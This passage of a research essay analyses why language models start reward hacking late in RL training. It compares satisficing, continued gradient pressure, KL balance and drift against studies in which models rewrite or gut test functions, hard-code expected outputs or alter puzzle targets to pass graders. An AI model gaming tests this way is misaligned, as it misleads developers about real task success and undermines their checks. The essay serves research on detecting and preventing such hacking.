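A policy might also prefer more reward only up to a point. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* considers models with preferences that developers didn't intend but could easily satisfy, such as a preference for a high score from a grader. It proposes that developers satisfy them. A model would get full marks on every task unless someone caught it undermining its developers' control, and perhaps a small bonus for good work. It would then have little to gain from cheating.

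To find out what a model would settle for, Redwood suggests offering it a choice between a guaranteed payment and a gamble, which could distinguish a satisficer from a maximiser. If the choice is between a certain 1 and a 90% chance of 1.5, an agent that maximises expected reward takes the gamble, which is worth 1.35 on average, while an agent content with 1 takes the certain payment.

There is little evidence that ordinary training produces such preferences. Redwood points to signs that some models care about their scores, but these don't show that the models would stop caring once their scores reached some level. When the post's author offered Claude Opus 4.6 a version of the deal, the model generally denied having such preferences. In one of two conversations it reluctantly chose a charity donation, and in the other it declined to choose. However, a model that did want high scores might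 also deny it if it expected developers to disapprove.

Developers could also instill the preference themselves. Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* suggests doing so before reinforcement learning begins. When the model hacks a flawed reward, training might strengthen this fairly harmless preference instead of a more dangerous motive. Developers could then satisfy the preference once the model was in use.

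*Early-stage empirical work on "spillway motivations"* describes a first test with Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers first trained the model on synthetic documents about an assistant that wants a task score of 1 and doesn't care about scoring higher. They then trained it on 200 worked examples in which the assistant hadn't got the score it wanted and cheated on programming problems with faulty tests. Next, they ran GRPO on 93 problems that each had one incorrect test, so correct programs failed and programs with the expected outputs written into the code passed. Throughout GRPO, the prompt described the wish for a score of 1 as unmet. Afterwards, they gave the model held-out problems with a prompt stating that the score would be 1 whatever it did.

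The model then hacked about 10% of the time. Without the 200 worked examples, it hacked about 100% of the time, even with the same documents.

The result shows that hacking can depend on what a prompt says about the score, but it doesn't show that the model had a preference with a ceiling. If the score is 1 whatever the model does, a maximiser of that score has no reason to hack either. A fairer test would guarantee a score of at least 1 and let a hack raise it to 1.5. A learned habit could also explain much of the behaviour. When the prompt described the wish as unmet, the model hacked even on simple problems with correct tests, where an honest solution would have earned the same score. That looks more like a response to a phrase in the prompt than a desire for a score of 1. The researchers also note that the worked examples had already raised hacking to about 40% under the training prompt,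 while it stayed near zero under the other prompt, so GRPO had less room to increase it, though some of their runs don't fit that explanation.

### What a policy learns before it starts hacking

This leaves open what an ordinary run teaches a model about its reward. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, tracked this through training runs that ended in hacking. They trained models with GRPO on about 3,200 competitive programming problems. The proxy reward was the share of tests passed in an incomplete test suite with three loopholes. A program could return an object that tests as equal to anything, exit before the tests could fail it, or add a configuration file that interferes with the testing software. A complete test suite measured the true reward. The researchers counted a solution as a hack if it scored at least 0.8 on the incomplete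 suite and less than 0.1 on the complete one.

The researchers looked for three abilities: judging whether a solution is correct, predicting whether the training tests will accept it, and explaining how a wrong solution could pass. They call the combination PRIME, after the paper's title. To measure it, they had two other language models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, score the reasoning the model wrote during training and its answers to direct questions about a fixed set of solutions. They also looked for directions in the model's internal activations that corresponded to each ability. The two judge models agreed with each other on 94% of a sample and with human reviewers on 92%.

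In the main runs, with the 14-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct, the abilities appeared in order.

| Ability | Training step, from activations | Training step, from direct questions |
|---|---|---|
| Judging correctness | 22 | 27 |
| Predicting what the tests accept | 43 | 47 |
| Explaining how a wrong solution could pass | 96 | 103 |

True performance peaked at 49% near step 100. Sustained hacking, defined as hacks in at least 25% of solutions in two consecutive evaluations, began around step 164. By the end, the model had a pass rate of 86% on the proxy measure and hacked about 65% of the time, while its true performance had fallen to 12%.

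The model's reasoning about hacks changed as well. At step 40, it treated 82% of a fixed set of hacks as correct solutions and identified 11% as wrong. By step 200, it treated 14% as correct and identified 74% as wrong. About a third of the loophole explanations it gave when questioned directly never appeared in the reasoning it wrote during training, so that reasoning understated what it could work out.

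Beigi and colleagues also computed the share of the fixed hacks on which the model showed all three abilities. In some cases, this share predicted later hacking better than the current hacking rate did. Models that hacked less than 5% of the time but had a high share were hacking 37% of the time 20 steps later, compared with 25% for models that had started at 15% to 30% but had a low share.

These measurements are evidence against a purely habitual policy, because the model did represent something about its grader. Removing the three activation directions provided further evidence. It reduced hacking by 26 percentage points but hardly changed coding accuracy in a setting without a grader (61% before, 59% after). The removal also made ordinary failures more common, so it affected more than hacking.

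A model can represent the grader without wanting its approval. The direct questions were about whether a limited test suite would accept a given solution and how that solution might pass despite being wrong. A model can answer such questions well without using the answers when it writes code. Llama 3 8B Instruct had the highest PRIME score of the models compared, at 0.82, but hacked 48% of the time, less than the other instruction-tuned models. In the main runs, explanations of loopholes appeared about 60 steps before sustained hacking, whereas a maximiser should use a loophole as soon as it understands it. This delay is only weak evidence against maximising, because recognising a finished hack is easier than inventing one.

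### What happened when the evaluator changed

At about step 180, with hacking at 40%, Beigi and colleagues copied the model and continued training the copies under different rewards, without telling them about the change. In each of three copies, they closed two loopholes and left a different one open. Sixty steps later, hacks through the open loophole made up 61%, 54% and 49% of all solutions in the three copies. Scores for explaining that loophole rose 12 to 17 steps before its use did.

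The researchers trained another copy on the true reward. Its hacking fell to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%, but its PRIME score stayed at about 0.73. When they restored the faulty tests after 80 steps, sustained hacking returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. Closing all three loopholes also left the PRIME score at 0.73. Only random rewards lowered it, from 0.74 to about 0.15.

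A maximiser, a satisficer and a habitual policy could all move from one loophole to another, so the shift alone doesn't show that a model is a maximiser. A maximiser would look for the best option still available. A satisficer would find that its usual hack no longer earned enough, then widen its search and settle on another that did. In a habitual policy, the closed loopholes would stop earning reward while the open one kept earning it, so the gradient would shift probability from one habit to another without the policy predicting anything.

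The quick return of hacking is just as ambiguous. At a hacking rate of 3%, a group of eight rollouts contains at least one hack about 22% of the time, so training can reinforce hacking as soon as the faulty tests are restored, whereas the untrained model first had to come across the hacks.

The result is ambiguous because the weights kept changing. A clearer experiment would freeze the model at step 180, state in the prompt which loopholes no longer work, and see what it writes. A maximiser or a dissatisfied satisficer should switch strategies without further training, but a habitual policy should keep trying the closed loopholes.

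### Agents with a bounded target

Some experiments give an agent a target that it can reach and then record whether it stops. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) did this with two 2024 language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. They instructed each model to keep a quantity near a target. The quantity moved up and down at random, and at each of 100 steps the model chose how much to add to it. The model earned a small reward for adding more, but when the quantity was more than 10 units from the target, it lost 10 points for each unit of distance. It could see its past actions and rewards.

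Both models mostly held a single quantity at its target and added nothing when the level was high enough. When they had two independent quantities to manage, they often succeeded for a while and then pushed one far past its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini began increasing its additions to the second quantity by five at a time. By the end, it was adding as much as 325 in a step, and the quantity was nearly 11,000 above its target.

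Pihlakas and Kuriakose liken this to a runaway optimiser, but the model was not maximising the rewards it was shown, because each step at that distance lost about 110,000 points and gained at most 325. It was not satisficing either, because it had gone far past the target. They also suggest that the model copies the pattern of its own recent actions. That explanation fits the steady increments better and would make this behaviour a habit. The successes with one quantity don't establish satisficing, because a maximiser would also stop when going further would lower its score.

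In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) made satisfaction part of the reward. Small agents in a grid world had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. They also had needs to explore, pick things up and open doors, all of which grew over time. Relieving these needs earned reward, but at most 0.75 in total per episode. Metoyer then added an action that reset all three needs at once.

Without the reset action, 71 of 80 training runs learned to solve the task, compared with 2 of 80 with it. In all 200 layouts that Metoyer checked, an agent could have earned at least 1.46 by pressing reset once or twice and then solving the task. The trained policies chose among their actions almost at random, which suggests that they had learned very little, although they could appear to be content with an easy way to meet their needs. A penalty of 0.1 for each reset restored learning in every run.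 An agent that fails to pursue a higher reward may therefore have no standard for what is good enough, even when its designer built the reward around satisfaction.

### Telling the three apart

Shinriki and colleagues point out that a satisficer acts differently once it reaches the acceptable range, while a maximiser values its options the same way whether or not it has reached its target. A test should therefore vary a policy's estimates of its payoffs while keeping the task fixed.

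*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to change such beliefs. Models may distrust claims in a prompt, so the researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained two copies of each model on synthetic documents. In one copy's documents, graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of writing loops in the programming language Python, while the user or the developer prefers ordinary loops. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. If each copy then writes code in the style that graders reward according to its documents, the model is following the grader's preference over the user's or developer's.

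They applied this to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run without safety training. The tendency to side with the grader grew over the run, while preferences among the other authorities changed comparatively little. The model's honesty also came to depend on its beliefs about the grader. In one test, finishing a task meant breaking a promise to a supervisor, and what the grader supposedly rewarded affected whether the model broke it much more late in the run than early on. A purely habitual policy would not show this dependence. Che and Wu (2026), in *Greed Is Learned*, report something similar with payoffs the model can see, such as a balance or a score. Their trained policy pursued the displayed payoff at the expense of the real task, even in kinds of task it had not trained on, and followed the display when they moved it.

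The policies in both studies respond to reward, but so would a satisficer when only one option is good enough. Højmark and colleagues' method could distinguish a satisficer from a maximiser with one change to the documents. Suppose graders give list comprehensions 1.0 and ordinary loops 0.9, and the user prefers loops. A maximiser of the score would write comprehensions, while a satisficer with a threshold of 0.8 could write the loops the user prefers. Lowering the score for loops in stages would then reveal the threshold. A satisficer should abandon loops at about the same score regardless of the score for comprehensions, whereas a maximiser should abandon them as soon as comprehensions score higher.

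A model can appear to apply a threshold when it has only learned a habit of trying something else whenever it sees a low number. Researchers could check for this by changing the scale, for instance so that lower scores are better. A policy that responds to what the scores mean should adapt to the new scale, while one that just reacts to low numbers should now abandon good answers.

Researchers could also record what happens before the final choice, which Artinger and colleagues consider essential for identifying an aspiration level. If the documents list several acceptable solutions with different scores, a satisficer's reasoning should end soon after it finds the first one, while a maximiser's should go on to compare the rest. A short trace is weak evidence of satisficing by itself, because written reasoning can leave things out, as it did in Beigi and colleagues' runs. The evidence would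 be stronger if reordering the solutions also changed the answer, since order should affect a satisficer's choice but not a maximiser's.

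## What each view predicts about late reward hacking

Most published reports of training runs include much less data than such tests require. They usually give the reward, some measure of true performance and the step at which hacking became common. These data can still be evidence for or against satisficing if it predicts a different pattern from the other views.

The three views differ on what changes a policy after its reward plateaus. On the continued pressure view, the reward gradient still has an effect, so training should amplify any hack that scores above the group average, no matter when it appears in a rollout. On the balance of pressures view, the KL penalty comes to offset the gradient, so hacking should settle at a rate that depends on β. On the drift view, neither has much effect, so behaviour should change only through noise, in no consistent direction.

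### Search after failure

The satisficing view is most informative about hacking when honest work fails. In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), the economist Richard Cyert and the political scientist James March applied Simon's idea to companies. As *Structuring the situation* (2023) summarises their theory, a firm starts to search for alternatives when its performance on some goal, such as market share, falls below its aspiration level. Managers look first near the problem and the firm's current practices, then more widely if they find nothing good enough. Like Simon's seller, they take the first alternative they expect to meet the level. The level depends on the firm's past performance and its competitors' performance.

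Greve (2003) gives General Motors as an example in *Organizational Learning from Performance Feedback*. Its share of the US car market fell from 49% in 1980 to below 40% in 1987. It was still the world's largest carmaker, but its managers expected more. They began building cars with Toyota, bought stakes in Asian manufacturers and launched the Saturn brand.

A coding model that worked this way would respond to failed tests by varying its honest programs, then trying stranger approaches until something passed, which might be a hack. A model whose honest programs already passed would not search for one, even if the hack scored higher. Hacking should therefore begin only on tasks that the model can't yet solve honestly, though it could still begin late in a run.

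People sometimes cheat in this pattern. In *Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior*, Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma (2004) gave 154 students one minute per round to make words from seven letters, then had them check their own work, apparently anonymously. They asked some students to do their best, gave others a goal of nine words, and gave a third group the same goal plus $2 for each round in which they met it. When students had made eight valid words, they falsely claimed nine in 15% of cases without a goal, 34% with an unpaid goal and 48% with a paid one. They lied less when they were further from the goal.

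That last finding doesn't follow from Simon's rule, which treats a miss by one word the same as a miss by five. Schweitzer and colleagues suggest that people find small lies easier to justify and near misses more painful, but neither is necessarily true of a language model. The experiment also can't show whether people stop cheating once they are satisfied, because a tenth word earned nothing extra and so even a maximiser would have had no reason to lie about it.

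The evidence from firms is mixed. *Structuring the situation* reports well over 200 studies, mostly about profitability, and considers them good evidence of satisficing. But *Aspiration Levels and Exploration-Exploitation* cites a review in which only a little over half of the studies found that a shortfall triggers search. It also explains how a high aspiration level can narrow a search. Suppose one option pays between 0.5 and 1.5 and another between 0 and 1, with every value in each range equally likely. Someone with an aspiration level of 0.75 succeeds with the better option 75% of the time and with the worse one 25% of the time. At an aspiration level of 1, the figures are 50% and 0%, so the person learns to drop the worse option sooner. In laboratory experiments, people with a high aspiration level explored less than people with a moderate one.

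Search may also fail to reach a distant hack. Zeijen, Romagnoli and Marengo (2025), in *Signposts for Problemistic Search*, simulated agents that make local changes until they reach an aspiration level but reject any change that would lower their performance below a minimum. Some got stuck because every route to a better result passed through results below that minimum. A dissatisfied policy might likewise never find a hack if partial versions of it score worse than an honest attempt.

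A moving aspiration level makes the satisficing view hard to test. If the level catches up with the policy's own average score, many of its attempts fall short again and it resumes its search. Some researchers also think that very successful firms search because they have resources to spare. If either success or failure can lead to search, satisficing could explain hacking at any point in a run. The view makes a testable prediction only if we assume that the level stays below what honest solutions earn on mastered tasks and that success ends the search.

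### Pressure, balance and drift

If training pressure continues after the plateau, late reward hacking doesn't require dissatisfaction. Training raises the probability of a hack that scores above its group's average, so the start of hacking depends on when a rollout first finds one, which could be before the plateau or long afterwards. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) reports a case in which scores peaked early while newly discovered loopholes kept accumulating.

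If the KL penalty balances the reward, the policy should approach a stable hacking rate and stay there unless engineers reset the reference policy. In the earlier example of a hack that earns 1.5, that rate ranged from 0.05% to 98%, depending on β. But many penalties are too weak for the balance to matter. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026), which tried to predict when hacking would begin in coding runs, used a default β of 0.001 and a reward of 3 for passing the tests. At those values, the balance is so close to the maximum reward that this view and continued pressure predict much the same thing.

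A penalty also cannot guarantee less hacking without reducing the number of correct answers. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove this in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* by comparing two cases in which a grader accepts the same answers, but the correct answers in one case are the hacks in the other. The training data look identical, so any adjustment that uses only those data and makes hacks rarer in the first case makes correct answers rarer in the second.

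Drift might spread a hack that was already common, but it can't explain why a rare one takes over in run after run. Suppose that noise leaves the average hacking rate over many repeated runs unchanged. If that rate starts at one in a million, at most two runs in a million can be hacking half the time or more at any given point, because otherwise the average would have risen. If it starts at 10%, up to a fifth of runs could be hacking that often.

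### A model of discovery and spread

The two-stage model below estimates how late continued pressure can produce a hack. It is an original derivation for this comparison, not a published result. Each step draws 256 rollouts, 16 on each of 16 prompts, as in Deng and colleagues' default setting. Until training rewards a hack, every rollout has the same independent chance of being one. The model assumes that learning on one prompt does not spread to others, and it has no KL penalty, entropy bonus or clipping.

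In the discovery stage, a hack with a probability of one in a million first appears after about 3,900 steps on average (1,000,000/256). At one in 100,000, the average is about 390 steps. By chance alone, a tenth of runs would find the one-in-a-million hack within about 410 steps, and another tenth would still not have found it after 9,000.

The runs in Deng and colleagues' dataset averaged about 230 steps. A run of that length has a 6% chance of sampling a one-in-a-million hack and a 45% chance of sampling one that is ten times as common. So hacks that regularly take over in short runs must either start out more common than this or become more common before training has rewarded any. The latter is plausible, because Beigi and colleagues' model could explain loopholes well before it regularly used them. If a hack's probability started at one in a million and doubled every 100 steps, the expected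 number of times it had been sampled would reach one by about step 480.

Whether the hack then spreads depends on what the other rollouts on the same prompt earned. The table gives the advantage of a single hack in a group of 16 rollouts when honest successes earn 1 and failures earn 0.

| The other 15 rollouts | Hack earns 1 | Hack earns 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| All fail | +3.87 | +3.87 |
| 7 succeed, 8 fail | +1.00 | +1.78 |
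| 14 succeed, 1 fails | +0.26 | +1.91 |
| All succeed | 0 | +3.87 |

Under a pass/fail reward, the hack gains nothing if the honest solutions all pass and a great deal if they all fail. Satisficing predicts the same pattern, but the calculation doesn't depend on whether the policy is satisfied. If the hack earns 1.5, however, it gains as much on a mastered task as on an impossible one, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Without that division, the hack's lead over the group average would shrink steadily down the column, from 1.41 to 0.47.

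Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from experiments with a hidden bonus. It describes hacking as a competition between gradients, in which the bonus's gradient dominates when the intended task is saturated or too hard.

When the hack and the honest solution earn the same, a positive advantage isn't enough for the hack to catch up, because training reinforces the honest solution as well. For a noise-free gradient and a pass/fail grader, Moya and colleagues derive the rate at which the logarithm of the ratio of hacks to correct answers changes:

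rate = p(1 − p) × (leakage + hack bias).

Here p is the share of answers that the grader accepts. Hack bias is never negative and, other things equal, grows with the hacks' share of accepted answers, because hacks then contribute more to the gradient. Leakage can be negative, but it is positive if the change that favours correct answers over rejected ones also favours hacks over correct answers.

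If a prompt has one honest solution, one hack and one failing answer, each with its own raw score, the sum in brackets is 2q − 1, where q is the hack's share of accepted answers. Whichever accepted answer is already more common then gains share, as in the earlier example of two correct solutions. This favors the honest solution on the ordinary task described earlier and the hack on the hard one. Near the ceiling, p(1 − p) is close to zero, so the mix hardly changes.

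The assumption that learning doesn't spread between prompts has the largest effect on the timing. Deng and colleagues' main dataset has 992 problems, so each comes up about once every 62 steps. Under that assumption, even if finding the hack once doubled its probability on that prompt, finding it there again would take about 1.9 million more steps on average, so the hack would never become common.

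Suppose instead that each time the policy finds the hack, the hack's probability doubles on every prompt. The average waits for successive finds are then about 3,900 steps, 1,950, 980 and so on, which add up to about 7,800. Half of that time passes before the first find, and the last few doublings come almost together. Hacking would therefore rise suddenly after thousands of uneventful steps, although the training process had not changed.

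Real runs fall somewhere between these extremes. Deng and colleagues' simulator tracks the probability of correct answers, hacks and other answers on each prompt. It samples rollouts and updates the probabilities using GRPO-style advantages. It also uses estimates from real runs of how rewarding a behaviour on one prompt changes what the policy does on others. Its predictions of the median onset of hacking in new settings were off by 11% on average, which suggests that sampling and the spread of behaviour between prompts explain much of when hacking starts.

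More rollouts per prompt should make hacking start earlier. Going from 16 to 64 cuts the average wait for a one-in-a-million hack from 3,900 steps to about 980. Each discovery of the hack then has less effect, because the update averages over more rollouts, but discoveries are four times as frequent. On a prompt where every other rollout fails, the average push towards the hack roughly doubles.

### Where the predictions differ

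The next table assumes that the hack earns more than an honest solution, that honest solutions meet the satisficer's standard on mastered tasks, and that β is large enough for a balance below the maximum reward.

| | Satisficing | Continued pressure | Balance of pressures | Drift | Separates the views? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Onset relative to the plateau | On tasks stuck below the standard, never after success | Any time, including long after success | As reward approaches its plateau | Any time, different in each run | Yes |
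| Harder tasks | More hacking | More on unsolved tasks, but mastered tasks also at risk | More hacking | No consistent effect | Only if mastered tasks are included |
| More rollouts per step | Earlier, on unsolved tasks only | Earlier | Earlier, with the same final rate | Slower change | Partly |
| Weaker KL penalty | No effect on mastered tasks | Earlier | Higher final rate | Runs differ more | Yes, on mastered tasks |
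| More entropy | Earlier, on unsolved tasks only | Usually earlier | Higher final rate for rare hacks | No consistent effect | Hardly |
| Longer training | No effect on mastered tasks | More hacking | Little effect once settled | Runs differ more | Yes |

The clearest test is to keep training on tasks the policy has mastered. If most runs eventually start to hack, the satisficing view is wrong about those runs, and so is the drift view if the hack was rare at the start. If most runs don't hack, the policy may be satisficing, but it may also never have sampled the hack, or the KL penalty may be preventing it from hacking. Researchers could rule out the sampling explanation by making the hack more common before training, and could check the penalty explanation by lowering the penalty's coefficient, β, partway through. A satisficer should then keep behaving as before, while a policy restrained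 by the penalty should move to a new and predictable hacking rate.

Hacking on hard tasks is poor evidence for satisficing, because continued pressure and a balance of pressures also predict it. With a pass/fail grader, the onset row is much weaker evidence too. Under continued pressure, a hack earns no extra reward on a fully mastered prompt, so both views predict that hacking will begin on prompts the policy has not mastered. It may still appear on mastered prompts later, because a habit learned on unsolved ones can carry over. Training only on mastered tasks would avoid this confound.

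Entropy is a weak test because an entropy bonus has so little direct effect on options as rare as a one-in-a-million hack.

The definition of onset also affects the comparison. Deng and colleagues date onset to the first step where at least half of the rollouts are hacks, so a policy that settled at a 7% hacking rate would never count as having started. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead requires a gap between the proxy reward and a clean reward, along with a rise in shortcuts among high-scoring outputs. To detect a balance, researchers need the hacking rate over time as well as the step when it crossed a threshold.

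They also need the hack's starting rate, which bears on whether hacking arises purely from reinforcement learning or is already latent from earlier training, a question *Countdown-Code* (2026) raises. Measuring a low rate takes many samples. Before training, Deng and colleagues sampled 1,024 answers to each problem in their main dataset, about a million in all, which would turn up a one-in-a-million hack about once. On any single problem, the same sampling would miss a one-in-10,000 hack 90% of the time, so finding no hacks on a problem before training doesn't mean the chance was zero.

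## Evidence from coding tasks with exploitable tests

Coding tasks suit these questions because software can check both whether a program is correct and whether the model tampered with the tests. Three studies from 2026 each left a loophole in such a task and trained small models on it with GRPO. *Countdown-Code* uses an arithmetic game written in Python. *When Reward Hacking Rebounds* (Wu and Tang, 2026) uses problems from LeetCode, a website where programmers practise for job interviews, as do Deng and colleagues, who built the SimHack simulator.

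| | *Countdown-Code* | Wu and Tang | Deng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Eight, with 3 to 8 billion parameters | Phi-4-mini (4 billion) and Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B |
| Task | Reach a target number by arithmetic | Medium and hard LeetCode problems | Medium and hard LeetCode problems |
| Loophole | Edit the puzzle or its test | Rewrite the test function | Supply a test function, or hard-code the visible examples |
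| Reward | 1 if the test passes, plus a formatting reward | 0.5 if the code compiles, plus 3 if it passes | 0.5 if the code compiles, plus 3 if it passes |
| Runs | Eight models, then six of them again after fine-tuning | Five per model in the main experiment | 325, under 33 training recipes |
| Onset | Within 100 steps in fine-tuned models that hacked | Successful hacking from about step 25 | First step with hacks in half of rollouts; varies by recipe |

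In the main runs of all three studies, a successful hack earns the same reward as an honest solution, so the reward gradient can't favour hacking on problems that the policy always solves honestly. The studies can therefore show how hacking starts on problems where honest attempts often fail, but they provide little evidence on whether succeeding honestly makes a policy less likely to hack.

### An arithmetic game with an editable test

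In *Countdown-Code*, the model receives two files. One contains a few numbers and a target, such as 6, 83, 96 and 10 with a target of 57. The other contains a test that checks whether the model's expression uses each number once and reaches the target. The model returns edited versions of both files, so it can solve the puzzle, change the target or rewrite the test. A rollout counts as a hack if the test passes but the expression doesn't solve the original puzzle.

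Under direct reinforcement learning, only Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to hack, while the other six models got better at the puzzles. The researchers then fine-tuned those six on 15,599 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini, all of which had passed the test. About 1.2% of these solutions, or fewer than 200, were hacks that o4-mini had resorted to when it couldn't find an answer.

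After this fine-tuning, the models still almost never hacked at the start of reinforcement learning. Most began hacking within 100 steps, though the Qwen3 models took longer. The hacking rates of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B peaked at 80–90% during training and were above 96% in the final evaluation. Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B stayed below 20%, and Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero. Raising the share of hacks in the fine-tuning data to 5% made the smaller models hack reliably.

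In the most informative comparison, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was fine-tuned on data with the hacks removed and then put through the same reinforcement learning. Hacking stayed near zero, and the share of puzzles solved honestly levelled off at about 78%. The policy still failed about a fifth of the puzzles, even though the loophole stayed open. A satisficer that fell short so often should have widened its search, so either this policy did not do so or its search never reached a hack.

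In the runs that ended in hacking, the curves of true reward don't establish that honest progress stalled before the model turned to the loophole. In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, hacking began as honest success levelled off, and in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B it began as honest success fell. Hacking could itself have caused the levelling off, because a rollout that hacks can't also count as an honest solution. Suppose that the success rate of honest attempts rises from 50% to 62.5% while hacks grow from nothing to 20% of rollouts. Honest solutions then stay at 50% of all rollouts, although the model has become better at the puzzles.

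The two models whose honest success fell are harder to describe as satisficers, because they gave up solutions that already earned full reward. Simon's seller has no reason to abandon a good offer for another at the same price. Moya and colleagues explain that training allows models to give up such solutions because, with a pass/fail grader, expected reward depends only on the total share of accepted answers. If a policy goes from 60% honest solutions and 10% hacks to 20% honest solutions and 75% hacks, its average reward rises from 0.70 to 0.95.

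Single rollouts look more like Simon's rule. In a published example, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct tries three ways to reach 57, fails each time, decides that the puzzle may contain an error and changes the target to 175, which it can reach. It searches for a satisfactory answer and lowers its standard when it finds none. The fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct also describes failed attempts before it rewrites the test, but it may have copied that pattern from o4-mini, which cheated in the same circumstances. By the end of training, the 7B model hacked far more puzzles than its limited ability could explain, since the version fine-tuned on clean data could solve 78% of the puzzles.

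The researchers also tried subtracting a penalty of 0.25, 0.50 or 0.75 from the reward for a hack. In a group of eight rollouts with two honest solutions, two hacks and four failures, hacks and honest solutions both have an advantage of +1 when there is no penalty. With a penalty of 0.25, hacks have an advantage of +0.70 and honest solutions +1.26. With a penalty of 0.75, the values are −0.15 and +1.68. In the experiment, every penalty brought hacking below 20%, larger penalties worked better, and honest success kept improving. A satisficer with a standard of 0.7 would have accepted a hack as readily as before under the 0.25 penalty, since the hack would still earn 0.75. One with a standard of 0.9 would have rejected it, but increasing the penalty further should then have made no difference.

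The study supports the continued pressure view, in which training amplifies whatever rewarded behaviour the policy already samples. Drift can't explain a rise from near zero to 96%. But the researchers didn't train separately on puzzles that a model had mastered, so they couldn't test whether steady success would have prevented hacking.

### A return to hacking on LeetCode

Wu and Tang gave their models write access to the function that runs the tests, without prompting them to use it. Training ran for 200 steps, each with 16 rollouts on each of 16 problems. Both models went through the same three phases in all five runs.

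In about the first ten steps, the model rewrote the tests in many rollouts, but most of these hacks failed because its own program couldn't pass the new tests. From about step 10 to step 25, it mostly left the tests alone and tried to solve the problems. It then went back to rewriting the tests, but replaced the checks with print statements, which can't fail. Hacking dominated the rest of training. At the end, Phi hacked on 99.9% of held-out problems and Llama on 78.9%.

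Wu and Tang say hacking returned because honest reward was scarce. The study doesn't establish whether honest reward had also stopped improving by step 25, which matters for the satisficing view. Wu and Tang report that honest success rates remained low during the middle phase, but a low rate can still be rising, for example from 2% to 5%. The phase lasted only about 15 steps and came right after a ten-step warm-up in which the learning rate was still increasing. Phi trained without write access ended up solving 15.2% of the held-out problems, compared with 1.2% for the version that had learned to hack. Further honest progress was therefore probably still possible when hacking returned.

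They tested their explanation in two ways. Phi kept solving a mixture of easy and medium problems honestly and never returned to hacking, but Llama, which solved fewer of them, did. They then limited how many correct rollouts could contribute to each update, trying limits from 50 of the 256 down to 10. The lower the limit, the sooner both models went back to hacking.

The results on easier problems fit either explanation. Phi may have stayed honest because it was succeeding often enough, or because honest solutions earned enough reinforcement to crowd out the hacks. The limit on correct rollouts somewhat favours the second explanation. When the limit first takes effect, the policy still solves as many problems as before, so a satisficer would have no new reason to search, but training reinforces its honest solutions less. After some steps, though, weaker reinforcement also slows learning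 and leads to more failures, which could prompt a satisficer to search.

Wu and Tang suggest that the models learned what a passing program looks like during the honest phase, and that this helped them find the hack that worked. A simpler possibility is that the print-statement hack was rare at first and took time to turn up. By step 25, a run had produced 6,400 rollouts, enough to sample a one-in-a-thousand hack about six times. Counting each kind of rewrite at each step would help distinguish between the two explanations.

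Drift is an unlikely cause, since ten runs went through the same phases in the same order. The study can't test the balance-of-pressures view, because its KL coefficient of 0.001 is tiny next to the reward of 3 for passing the tests. The easier problems are the closest it comes to testing mastered tasks, but the models still failed some of them.

### Onset across 325 runs

Deng and colleagues used two loopholes. In 305 runs, the prompt mentioned that a function called run_tests would evaluate the solution, and the model could supply its own version. In the other 20, the prompt showed a few example tests, and a program could earn full reward by returning the expected outputs for those examples alone. The researchers varied the model's size, the order of the problems, the number of rollouts per problem, the learning rate and the KL coefficient. The runs produced more than 19.3 million rollouts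 in total.

The hacking rate before training predicted onset poorly. A policy that hacked more often at the start could take much longer to reach the 50% threshold. Prime Intellect found a closer relationship in a simpler setting, where Llama-3.2-1B wrote stories about an ancient forest and earned a hidden bonus for using a particular word. A word that appeared in 7.8% of stories before training appeared in half of them after 11 steps. One that started at 1.6% took 18 steps, one at 0.3% took 45, and one at 0.16% was just short of half after 100. These runs all used the same model and prompt. Across LeetCode problems and models of different sizes, the starting rate does not capture how often honest solutions compete with the hack or how readily a hack learned on one problem spreads to others.

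More rollouts per problem could bring onset forward, which both satisficing and continued pressure predict on unsolved problems.

Putting easy problems before hard ones also led to earlier hacking than many other orders did. Deng and colleagues suggest that when hard problems are concentrated late in training, correct solutions become rare and compete less with hacks. A satisficer whose standard had risen after easy successes would behave similarly, because the hard problems would leave it further below that standard. The researchers also used the simulator to help design four problem orders, which delayed the onset of hacking by 96.6% on average compared with four ordinary orders.

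To start a SimHack simulation, the researchers sample the untrained model to estimate how often it solves or hacks each problem. The simulator then draws rollouts and updates these probabilities step by step, using parameters fitted to real runs. Part of each update carries over to the next step, like momentum in a real optimiser. Repeating the simulation 100 times gives a range of estimates for when hacking begins.

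The researchers fitted SimHack to ten runs of the 0.6-billion-parameter model and used it to predict eight recipes for the 4-billion-parameter one. Its average error was 11.3%, lower than the 23.5% they got by using five real runs of a recipe to predict five others. Both figures include a low-learning-rate recipe that both methods predicted perfectly, presumably because none of its runs reached the threshold and all were assigned the last step as their onset. Without that recipe, the errors are about 12.9% and 26.9%.

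SimHack contains no aspiration level, meaning a standard for "good enough". A policy's success matters in it only by changing the group average and the probabilities. SimHack predicts onset well without an aspiration level, but the policies could still have one, since the fitted numbers might absorb part of its effect.

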